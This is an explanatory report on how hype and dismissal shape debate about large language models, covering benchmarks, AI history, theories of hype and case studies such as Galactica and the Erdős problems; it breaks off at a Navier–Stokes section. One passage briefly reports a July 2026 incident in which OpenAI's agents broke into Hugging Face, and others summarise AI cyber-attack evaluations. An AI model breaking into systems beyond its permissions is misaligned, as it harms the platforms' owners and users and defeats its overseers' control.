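# Hype and dismissal of large language models, and their effect on expert debate

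## What hype, dismissal and distorted debate mean

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people have argued about what they can do since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Companies sometimes hype them by claiming more than the evidence supports, and critics sometimes dismiss abilities that the evidence does support. A typical exchange began in April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied on X, as quoted by NewsX: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a step up over earlier models in simulated attacks on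 networks with no active defenders.

### What a capability claim has to contain

An LLM is a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes how it produces sentences and paragraphs one word at a time. Developers then train the network further to answer questions and do tasks. Some newer LLMs, called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. Nobody can tell from how an LLM is trained what the finished system will be able to do, so people find out by trying it.

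The usual way to test a large language model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, contains 898 real vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each one and has to write an attack that exploits it. A working attack scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the model's result is its average score.

Even a score this simple depends on choices that headlines rarely mention. One is the number of tries. ExploitGym allows one, while OpenAI reports some of its hacking tests as the chance of at least one success in twelve tries. A model that succeeds on 30 percent of tries would succeed at least once in twelve independent tries about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹²). The highest achievable score may also be below 100 percent. ExploitGym's makers estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of its vulnerabilities permit the attack the test requires.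 Once the best models get close to the highest achievable score, the benchmark is saturated, and a good model and a much better one get nearly the same score.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that developers extrapolate from finite test sets to general "capabilities", and that this extrapolation has no support without a theory of how the system produces its answers. This is a strong argument against concluding from an exam score that a model "reasons" or matches a postdoctoral researcher. It is much weaker when the claim is only that the model can do the task it was tested on. If a model writes code that breaks into a program, the break-in has succeeded regardless of how the model produced the code.

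Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later and found that the two camps in the argument over Mythos had partly been discussing different systems. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's combined index (with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were also close to saturated, which hid the gap.

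Dates matter for the same reason. In its first post, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the simulated attack Cooling Tower. By June, Epoch AI had recorded that the institute saw the April version complete it in three of ten attempts.

In another of the AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

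Anthropic had also claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence is stronger for exploiting them. Epoch AI judged that advance to be large and clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

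The same system can look impressive or ordinary depending on which of two accurate comparisons is used. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 65 percent of a set of real-world coding problems, while GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8 percent. GPT-5 stood out much less beside its contemporaries. Wildeford's *GPT-5* notes that the model failed to beat a rival, Grok 4, on a test of abstract reasoning, and that its advance on hard mathematics was in line with the existing trend.

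A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do at a given time and under given conditions. Nobody can check a claim that leaves out the model, the date, the conditions or the comparison.

### Hype, criticism, dismissal and underclaiming

Hype, or overclaiming, means claiming more for a system than the evidence supports. The word is also used more loosely, and Duarte (2024), in *As the AI Bubble Deflates, the Ethics of Hype*, separates ordinary excitement and promotion from exaggeration that misrepresents what AI can do. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. The same post criticizes talk of hype for mixing up technical questions with political ones. That is a good reason to use the word narrowly, because a tool can work exactly as its maker promises and still do harm.

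OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 involved hype. The company billed the model as giving "the best answer, every time" (Fortune, 2025), a claim no set of tests could support. Researchers also overclaim. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation, which severely overstated the result by ordinary ideas of what a human-level translator does. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) also treats the news articles, viral posts and endorsements that spread an exaggerated claim as part of producing the hype.

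Criticism weighs the evidence for a claim and finds it insufficient. Haigh doubted that ChatGPT could reason and tested it with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors in which the player does better by switching. Haigh changed a word or two of the puzzle in six different ways, each of which removed the advantage of switching, and ChatGPT still recommended switching every time. Anyone can see what Haigh tried and repeat it. The result applies to the ChatGPT of that time, so a reader who wants to know about a current model would have to run the six puzzles again.

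Dismissal rejects a claim without examining the evidence for it. Open Forum's *AI ‘nothingburgers’* (2026) has a section headed "AI isn't revolutionising science, either", which relies on a single case, Google DeepMind's GNoME project. GNoME's announcement of 2.2 million new material structures did not hold up when experts examined it. The experts' examination was criticism, but the heading makes a judgement about all of science from that one failure. The article ends by acknowledging that some models are leading to "genuine breakthroughs".

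LeCun's line about Mythos is a more borderline case. He was answering a post by the security company Aisle, which claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Aisle had tested whether models could find flaws but not whether they could exploit them, which is where the evidence for a jump in ability is strongest. A verdict on the whole "drama" therefore goes further than the test supports. LeCun may have meant only the panic and not the model, but his post is too short to tell.

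Bowman coined the term "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply current systems are significantly less capable than they are. For example, a paper might cite an old model's failure as a fault of current models. Bowman observes that people who overclaim usually exaggerate their own work, whereas underclaiming often plays down someone else's. Dismissal and underclaiming overlap, but a researcher can underclaim by carefully citing a sound experiment that is out of date.

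Critics can also add to hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and warns about them. Haigh applies it to the 2023 statement in which hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The label fits only if the claims that the criticism accepts are inflated, so calling a warning criti-hype doesn't show that it is wrong.

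### Early promises and the AI winter

People have overclaimed about AI since the field was named. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, and Bender calls it a marketing term even in that first use. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years. Haigh (2023) writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* that the boosters were wrong, "though their critics were not always right".

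Popular histories say that such promises twice led to an "AI winter", a period when money and interest dried up, first in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, but Haigh disputes their account of the first. They blame it on a critical American report on machine translation in 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973. Yet the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while its parent society grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. Membership measures interest, not money, and Haigh allows that the famous laboratories may have suffered. Even so, the best-known lesson about AI hype rests partly on a collapse that the field as a whole did not go through.

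The later AI winter did happen, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, 2024) traces it to expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. The showpiece, XCON, began with 480 rules and worked out the parts list for orders of large computers. Start-ups multiplied, and the American defence research agency DARPA promised Congress military uses. At the field's 1984 conference, the researcher Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster", with funding vanishing and everyone hurriedly renaming their projects. McDermott said some people were calling this the AI Winter.

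Much of it happened. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Customers found they had to hire new experts to maintain software that was meant to replace experts. By 1989, XCON's owner had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The slump lasted about two decades.

During the same boom, AI researchers badly underrated neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt with them had met "any degree of success", and the other major textbooks of the era left them out. Haigh notes that the people who kept working on them used other names for the work, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. AI specialists thus oversold one approach while dismissing the one that all LLMs now use.

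### When a machine passes the test

AI researchers complain that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Tesler notes in his *CV* that people usually quote the line with "artificial intelligence" as its subject. That version loses his point, which was about people who define humanity by its unique intelligence and so must find another name for whatever a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do. In an older case, intelligence tests of the 1930s gave numerical calculation a prominent place. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg's view that testers downgraded it because calculating machines had spread.

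"Goalpost shifting" is the current name for the complaint that people replace a test of machine ability with a harder one after a machine passes it. For example, François Chollet published a reasoning test called ARC in 2019, OpenAI's o3 model partly beat it in 2024, and a harder ARC-AGI-2 followed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) discusses the suspicion that people redefine intelligence on purpose to keep machines out, as well as the innocent explanation that each revision reflects a better understanding of intelligence. Tests also get replaced for a practical reason, because a test can no longer rank systems once they all score near the maximum. The complaint has force when someone calls a test decisive and then gives no credit to a machine that passes it, but proving this requires a record of what the person said beforehand.

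### Three tests of distortion

Distortion means a measurable gap between what people say or believe in a debate and either the evidence or what the participants think. Loud disagreement alone is not distortion. Researchers can use a theory of how hype and dismissal reinforce each other to decide where to look for such a gap, but only observation can show that one exists. Three tests cover the ways an expert debate might go wrong.

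The most direct test of distortion is whether claims differ from the evidence. Other researchers can check this by rerunning the same system under stated conditions, scoring forecasts, following claims to their outcomes, and examining whether papers that cite a study report it correctly. Media measurements help only in combination with these methods, because a count of excited headlines measures the tone of the coverage, not its accuracy. Polls and experiments can compare what the public believes with what the systems do.

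This report applies the same standard to claims that LLMs can or cannot do something, but the evidence needed differs. One sound success refutes the claim that LLMs cannot do a task, while showing that a model does it reliably takes many trials. A denial can also be accurate about the models of its day but wrong as a forecast, so the description and the forecast should be judged separately.

Researchers may also misjudge each other's views. Their beliefs about what others in their field think are called sociological beliefs. Surveys are the main evidence of how accurate these beliefs are, provided they ask respondents both what they think and what share of their colleagues agree. If 40 percent of a sample held a view and the average guess was 60 percent, the distortion would be 20 points. The more common kind of survey, with only the first question, cannot detect this distortion, though a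 poll like the one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence does establish what its respondents believe. Personal impressions are a poor substitute for surveys that ask both questions. In the post *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, Bachman, a mathematics professor, reports hearing far more calls to resist hype in academic circles than hype itself, while friends in business feel that AI is being forced on them. Each group could easily misjudge what the other thinks.

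Whether publicity steers research is the hardest of the three to establish. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the expert-systems boom with the LLM boom and observes that busts affect research funding and trends as well as commercial investment. Funding records, citation counts and case histories can show people and money moving, and surveys can record researchers' reasons for moving. But a method that works attracts both publicity and researchers, so one would expect researchers to crowd around LLMs even if publicity had no effect. The evidence has to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of good results, for instance by finding a line of work that kept its results and lost its publicity. Protein folding may be such a case. Haigh describes it as losing public attention to chatbots, at least for a time, although work on it had just won a Nobel prize. If scientists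 left the subject while its results held up, the loss of publicity would be a likely reason.

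## Explanations of why exaggerated claims and rebuttals feed each other

Companies exaggerate partly to make money, but that doesn't explain why some critics exaggerate too, or why the two sides don't converge as evidence comes in. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of which describe a series of causes and effects that others could check step by step.

### Promises that become obligations

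The sociology of expectations studies how predictions affect the people who make and hear them. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. A developer makes a broad promise, which attracts money and allies. The backers then turn it into specific targets, and a developer who misses them has to renew the promise or lose the backers. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, called expectations "performative" because they attract interest to a project and so help to bring about what they describe. AI investment may work this way. Hendrix, in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, sees it as both requiring hype and causing it. Jascha Bareis has studied the publicity around ChatGPT, where the early stages of this process are easiest to see.

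Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, examined xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s new genetic methods revived the idea, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. People in the field whom Brown and Michael interviewed years later considered those hopes naive. A kidney surgeon recalled that a prominent scientist had raised unrealistic expectations and that a drug company had believed them.

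Brown and Michael also asked whether stem cells would disappoint in the same way. The surgeon thought not, because putting a pig kidney into a person went "against basic biology" and stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls", since people looking for money are under pressure to hype. Brown and Michael point out that the optimistic forecast helps stem cell research gather support and the sceptical one hinders it. On this theory, rebuttals arise because sceptics are competing for money and allies too. Sceptics can also be wrong. In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

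The obligation is the weakest part of the theory. Brown and Michael note that entrepreneurs can profit as soon as a promise raises the value of their shares, while investors, patients and policymakers are usually the ones harmed if it fails years later. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to a newer field. If people usually face no penalty for missing their promises, the theory explains why hype starts but not why anyone has to keep it up.

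Brown and Michael also use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough". People who do the research are uncertain because they know how much can go wrong. People who use the results are more confident, while outsiders and competitors are doubtful, often on moral, economic or political grounds. That could produce a debate in which confident users argue with doubtful outsiders and few people hear the researchers' caution. Brown and Michael say that scientists who make confident claims are acting as entrepreneurs, using their research to attract investment. This makes the idea hard to refute, because any scientist who makes bold claims can be counted as an entrepreneur. Comparing what the same scientists say in private and in their funding pitches would help test it.

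### The Gartner curve

People in business often explain the same rise and fall with the hype cycle, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Gartner calls it an "objective map" and divides it into five phases. A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking (the Innovation Trigger), and expectations then exceed the evidence (the Peak of Inflated Expectations). Early adopters report poor results (the Trough of Disillusionment). Those who persist learn what the technology is good for (the Slope of Enlightenment), and the technology comes into ordinary use (the Plateau of Productivity).

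The order of stages in Gartner's hype cycle makes sense for a technology that succeeds, but people often draw the curve after they know which technologies succeeded. Gartner's Jackie Fenn adapted it from an earlier graph by Fosdick, and the blogger David Gerard points out that Fosdick never presumed that technologies would follow this path. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* acknowledges that some technologies never leave the trough.

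Estimates of how many technologies follow the Gartner hype cycle differ. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 emerging technologies in which most went through all five phases. According to the Wikipedia article *Gartner hype cycle*, The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth follow the whole curve and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which tried to give the curve a theoretical basis, acknowledged that researchers had had little success in verifying it. Any such count depends on which technologies are included, and a list of those that people still talk about will leave out many failures.

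The hype cycle curve is also easy to fit to any news. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* reported that many bosses were sliding into the trough over generative AI, but also that some 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, twice as many as that February. A promoter can call bad news the trough and expect a recovery, a sceptic can call good news the peak and expect a crash, and neither has to check whether a particular system works. To make the curve testable, forecasters would have to say beforehand what they are measuring and when it will fall.

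### Incentives inside research

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, traces much of the hype to the research community. It begins when developers infer a general ability, such as reasoning, from a benchmark score, a step that Bender criticises. This inference can be wrong. BERT, an earlier language model, did well on a test of argument comprehension by exploiting accidental statistical cues in the questions.

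Private investment in AI came to about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure. Investors want quick results, which gives researchers a reason to exaggerate how fast and original their work is and to play down its safety problems. Thais calls this the "novelty trap", a term from an earlier scholar, Rayner. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to advertise a better result. Journalists often lack the background to check what they are told. Their coverage influences funders and researchers, and more money goes to the approach already in the headlines, which in Thais's account is building ever larger models.

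Thais has examples for most of these links, but they can't show how much hype the loop adds. Comparing researchers who depend on company money with those who don't would be one way to find out. If the two groups describe similar results in equally inflated terms, the financial part of the explanation is wrong. Money may also have gone to larger models simply because they worked.

The chain doesn't include critics who go too far, although they also benefit from novelty and attention. Thais's own paper, for example, dismisses self-driving cars on the grounds that "only a handful of prototype vehicles" had been tested on public roads, citing a 2019 source. By 2024, Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

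### Criti-hype and the marketing charge

Vinsel's idea of criti-hype gives one reason critics exaggerate. Critics want their work to matter, and a powerful technology is a more important target than a mediocre one, so they have a motive to accept a company's large claims. When reporters cover the critics' warnings, the claims look better supported because the company's opponents are repeating them.

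According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a related complaint in 2024 that academics who publicly decry the harms of technology often study the latest products, which few people use yet, instead of technologies that are already hurting people. Comparing the topics of critical papers with records of harm would test this. The complaint fits LLMs less well now that so many people use them.

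Accusing critics of criti-hype is also a convenient way to dismiss them. LeCun (2023), then a scientist at Meta, praised the paper that coined the term and applied it to work that "magnifies the imagined dangers" of a new technology. He was using a critic's term against his company's critics, and by calling the dangers "imagined" he assumed they weren't real. Emily Bender (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of critics in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objecting that AI boosters call their opponents denialists so that they can dismiss them out of hand. Either accusation lets people skip the other side's evidence, which gives the people accused good reason to feel ignored.

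The marketing charge goes further because it concerns companies' own warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the argument most fully in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They argue that an executive who says a product could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power". Investors then pay more for the product, and governments turn to its makers for advice. Rules written for such a dangerous technology can then be so costly that small competitors can't comply.

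Commercial motives can't fully explain the warnings about AI, because many come from people with nothing to sell. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the ideas behind the 2023 warnings to LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, six years before OpenAI existed. The article acknowledges that Elon Musk gets publicity from sounding the alarm, but adds that he may believe it, and that Yudkowsky's background in an obscure online community doesn't make him wrong. Luccioni and LaCroix's list of alarming headlines includes one about an Anthropic filing that mentions existential risks to humanity. American securities law requires companies to disclose material risks to investors, so a warning in a filing is weak evidence of a sales pitch.

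A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits from it, just as houses burn down even though smoke alarm makers profit from talk of fires. But if a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because it profits either way, the warning should neither raise nor lower a reader's estimate of the danger. The reader needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as outside tests. Tone is no substitute for that evidence. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) observes that someone with real experience of AI may express it with the same urgency and sweeping predictions as hype.

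### Two diagnoses from late 2026

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that the argument over the accuracy of AI hype misses its main harm. In their account, the industry portrays AI as transformative, inevitable and urgent, which helps it gather money and power and spread AI quickly through other sectors, while the public loses its say over where the technology goes. They therefore reject the usual remedy of teaching people how AI works and call instead for "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of the people who hype AI and organising to pursue other paths for AI.

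Correcting a claim doesn't undo its effects on power, and an accurate claim may concentrate power better than a false one. But the proposed remedy of undermining companies' legitimacy gives critics little reason to follow the evidence, because a campaigner with that goal gains nothing by admitting that one of a company's claims held up. The argument that correction leaves the industry's power intact would also look weaker if teaching officials more about the systems led them to buy fewer.

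Luccioni and LaCroix worry that protests against AI can help AI companies. The word "AI" can mean a method, a product, a data center or an imaginary future machine. They argue that people who protest against all of these at once make "AI" sound like a single being with a will of its own. Companies already describe it that way, which makes their products seem more powerful and their decisions harder to see.

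Luccioni and LaCroix use climate change to show the harm of using "AI" as a vague term. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel in the next few years but should "lean into AI" to become sustainable. The programs that help most with climate modelling and materials research are mostly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centers. Calling both "AI" allows the promise of the small programs to justify the energy use of the large models. Luccioni and LaCroix recommend naming the exact tool. *Research as Resistance* (2025) makes a similar proposal and adds that precise names would also help people describe what the technologies do well.

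The advice is good, but Luccioni and LaCroix don't always follow it. They cite a finding that coding tools made developers 19 percent slower without saying in the text that the tools dated from early 2025.

Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that protest strengthened AI companies is also doubtful, since their paper lists San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted data center construction. They could reply that those campaigns had a specific target, and they do describe local resistance to data centers as a response to real harms. They also argue that talk of "rogue" AI protects companies from ordinary responsibility, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards,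 the Los Angeles Times reported. Luccioni and LaCroix further say that stories of catastrophe distract people from present harms, but an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no such effect among its readers.

Both papers support campaigns against a particular data center or contract. They differ over campaigns against AI in general, and nobody has yet compared what the two kinds of campaign achieve.

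### Who does the talking

A debate can also look more extreme than its participants because the people with the strongest views talk the most. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 hold extreme views and each post online ten times a week, while the other 80 each post once every two weeks. The 20 with extreme views write 200 of the 240 weekly posts, or 83 percent.

Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers are boosters, 10 dismiss everything the boosters say, and the other 80 hold views in between. Each of the two extreme camps writes 100 posts a week, and the other 80 researchers write 40 in total. A reader who treats the posts as a fair sample would guess that 83 of the 100 researchers hold extreme views, when only 20 do. Even if every post is honest, the reader would conclude that the field has split into two equal sides with a small group in between.

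The mistake can then reinforce itself. Some moderate researchers who read the same posts may decide that joining in isn't worth the trouble. If half of the 80 moderates stop posting, the weekly total falls to 220 and the share of extreme posts rises to 91 percent. Boosters and dismissers see mostly each other's posts, so each camp can come to believe that it is answering half the field when it is answering a tenth of it.

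The error depends on how much more often the extreme researchers post. If they posted five times as often as the others, instead of twenty times, they would write 56 percent of the posts. If everyone posted equally often, there would be no error. Counting authors instead of posts would also remove it, since anyone who read everything for two weeks would see 100 names, 20 of them extreme. Testing whether a real field works like this would require the posting records and private views of the same people. Surveys have found that AI researchers misjudge what their colleagues think. Differences in who posts would produce this result, but misleading press coverage could too.

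## Four public episodes from claim to outcome

If hype and rebuttal feed each other, following particular claims from announcement to outcome should show the steps. Four claims have enough of a public record for this, the first about a Meta language model in 2022 and the last about a famous mathematics problem in 2026.

### Galactica

On November 15, 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public web demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Meta's team said the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that it would turn a typed prompt into a paper with references and formulas.

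*Galactica* (2022), by Ross Taylor and colleagues at Meta, gave evidence for part of this. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model got 20.4 percent right, while a much larger Google model got 8.8 percent. That is a good research result, but few people would say a system that gets four in five problems wrong can solve maths problems. The website also carried a warning that language models make things up and that nobody should follow their advice without checking it.

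Scientists soon tried Galactica on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reported that its answers were wrong or biased every time but sounded right, and that it had credited an invented paper to a real researcher. Other users got it to write an encyclopedia article about the history of bears in space. Black's test was better because he used the tool for its advertised purpose, while the other users asked for nonsense. Meta took the demo down on November 17 but left the model available to researchers. LeCun complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

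The critics were right about Galactica, but the idea behind it, that a language model could help people find their way through the scientific literature, was much more successful. By October 2025 GPT-5 was finding papers that an expert had missed, though OpenAI's staff overstated what it had done.

### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand unproved conjectures and questions. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that lists them and marks which are open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems, which he called "previously unsolved", and had also got further with another eleven. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, as The Decoder reported.

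Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. When Bloom marks a problem as open, he only means that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it.

The mistake was possible because "finding" a solution can mean working it out or looking it up, and because a problem marked "open" on Bloom's list may already have been solved. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck used the phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had done. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." LeCun joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". By October 20 the original post was gone and staff who had spread it had apologised.

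LeCun had promoted Galactica three years earlier with a claim that failed in a similar way. His record alone proves little, but it is a reason to doubt that the people who hype AI and the people who debunk it are separate groups.

In his careful rebuttal, Bloom said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough" without embellishment. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, saw time-consuming jobs such as literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Neither said that language models would never solve an open problem.

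Language models started solving open Erdős problems within three months. Tao keeps a public wiki page of AI contributions to these problems. In January 2026 he judged that AI had solved problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another, more or less on its own, and nobody could find an earlier solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes a more systematic attempt. The team ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked open and settled 13. Gemini produced apparently new solutions to five and found existing solutions to the other eight.

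The team concluded that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data as if it were new. The five new solutions are therefore real but modest, and anyone counting AI's successes has to search the literature first.

Many counts mix the two kinds of success. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that AI tools had helped solve around 100 of the 1,179 Erdős problems by mid-February. It said the tools began with a "souped-up literature search" and went further in at least two cases. The headline's "solves" therefore includes some of the same kind of searching that had embarrassed OpenAI four months earlier.

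The next result concerns the unit distance problem, which is too well known for obscurity to explain the result. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, an arrangement of points with more such pairs than he thought possible. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. By September, AI systems had made substantial contributions to solving dozens of Erdős problems, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*.

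Weil's claim was false when he made it, but a similar claim about later models would have been true within months. Bloom's rebuttal still stands because it was about what GPT-5 had done with ten particular problems. Anyone who concluded from the episode that language models could only look things up was wrong by January.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, published an essay with this title in February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic changed everyone's life, and argued that AI had crossed an important threshold and could now help create systems that improve themselves. He wrote that one of the newest models "had something that felt, for the first time, like judgment." Fortune republished the essay, CNBC interviewed Shumer, and the essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views. X counts a view when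 a post appears on someone's screen, so certainly far fewer people read it to the end.

Paulo Carvao, in Forbes, found some of Shumer's advice sound but thought the essay read at times like a sales pitch, since it urged people to pay for the most advanced AI tools. Dan Milmo and Aisha Down pointed out in The Guardian that Shumer had once announced a model as the world's top open-source one, "which it was not". Both are good reasons not to rely on Shumer's word, but neither is evidence about whether the new models could do what he described, which other people could test.

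The writer Edward Zitron criticized the evidence. He accepted that coding models could test products and fix some bugs, but objected that Shumer implied they did this without human input and "correctly every time (or ever!)". Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Hacking a network differs from building an app, but it is similarly long technical work. The result supports Zitron's doubts about reliability and counts against the suggestion that models never get such work right.

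Ari Colaprete's reply, "Something Big Is (not) Happening", conceded more than its title suggests. Colaprete called an LLM fundamentally "a writing machine" and said that if developers train it to write things that serve a mechanical function, it will tend to succeed, "even with vast intricacy". A reader could accept all of that and still agree with Shumer about what the models would soon do to office work, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the ability.

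Shumer issued no correction, but he told CNBC that he hadn't meant to scare people and that his "core message" was that workers should try the tools, which is much milder than the comparison with the pandemic. Ten months is too short to judge a warning about jobs, and outsiders can hardly check the claim about self-improving AI because the companies hold most of the evidence. The mention of judgement is too vague to score.

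In this exchange, only Zitron raised a point that a test could settle. Carvao, Milmo and Down gave readers reasons to distrust the author, and Colaprete largely accepted the claimed abilities but disputed their importance.

### The mathematicians' letter of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after the unit distance result, news agencies reported that mathematicians had warned governments about AI hype. Over 150 professors backed the warning, according to *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Futurism called the warning "perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet" and presented it as a judgement on AI's ability to solve hard mathematical problems.

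The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) uses "Don't believe the hype" as the heading of one of its recommendations to policymakers. The text under it states that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, and recommends that governments consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. It contains no judgement about which problems AI can or can't solve. In the preamble, the working group allows that the new tools may already have opened a significant chapter in the history of mathematics.

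Most of the declaration's eleven pages cover other matters. The working group worries that models reuse published ideas without credit and produce plausible but wrong proofs, and that careers will come to depend on access to company tools. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and governments to pay for public computing. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), the mathematician Michael Harris, one of the group's sixteen members, complained about the public's "distorted image of the purposes and priorities of mathematics". *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) traces the declaration to a workshop in Leiden the previous autumn, so it was not a reply to the unit distance result.

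The Next Web reported 37 verified signatories on the first day, AFP reported more than 150, and the online list later reached 2,616. The signatories include doctoral students and physicists as well as professors of mathematics. The International Mathematical Union, the main international body for the subject, also endorsed the text.

The headlines had presented a broad statement about a profession's values as a judgment of AI's capabilities. A policymaker who read only the headlines might have expected AI's mathematical claims to keep failing, but three months later the largest one so far held up.

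### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density they can be written as

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

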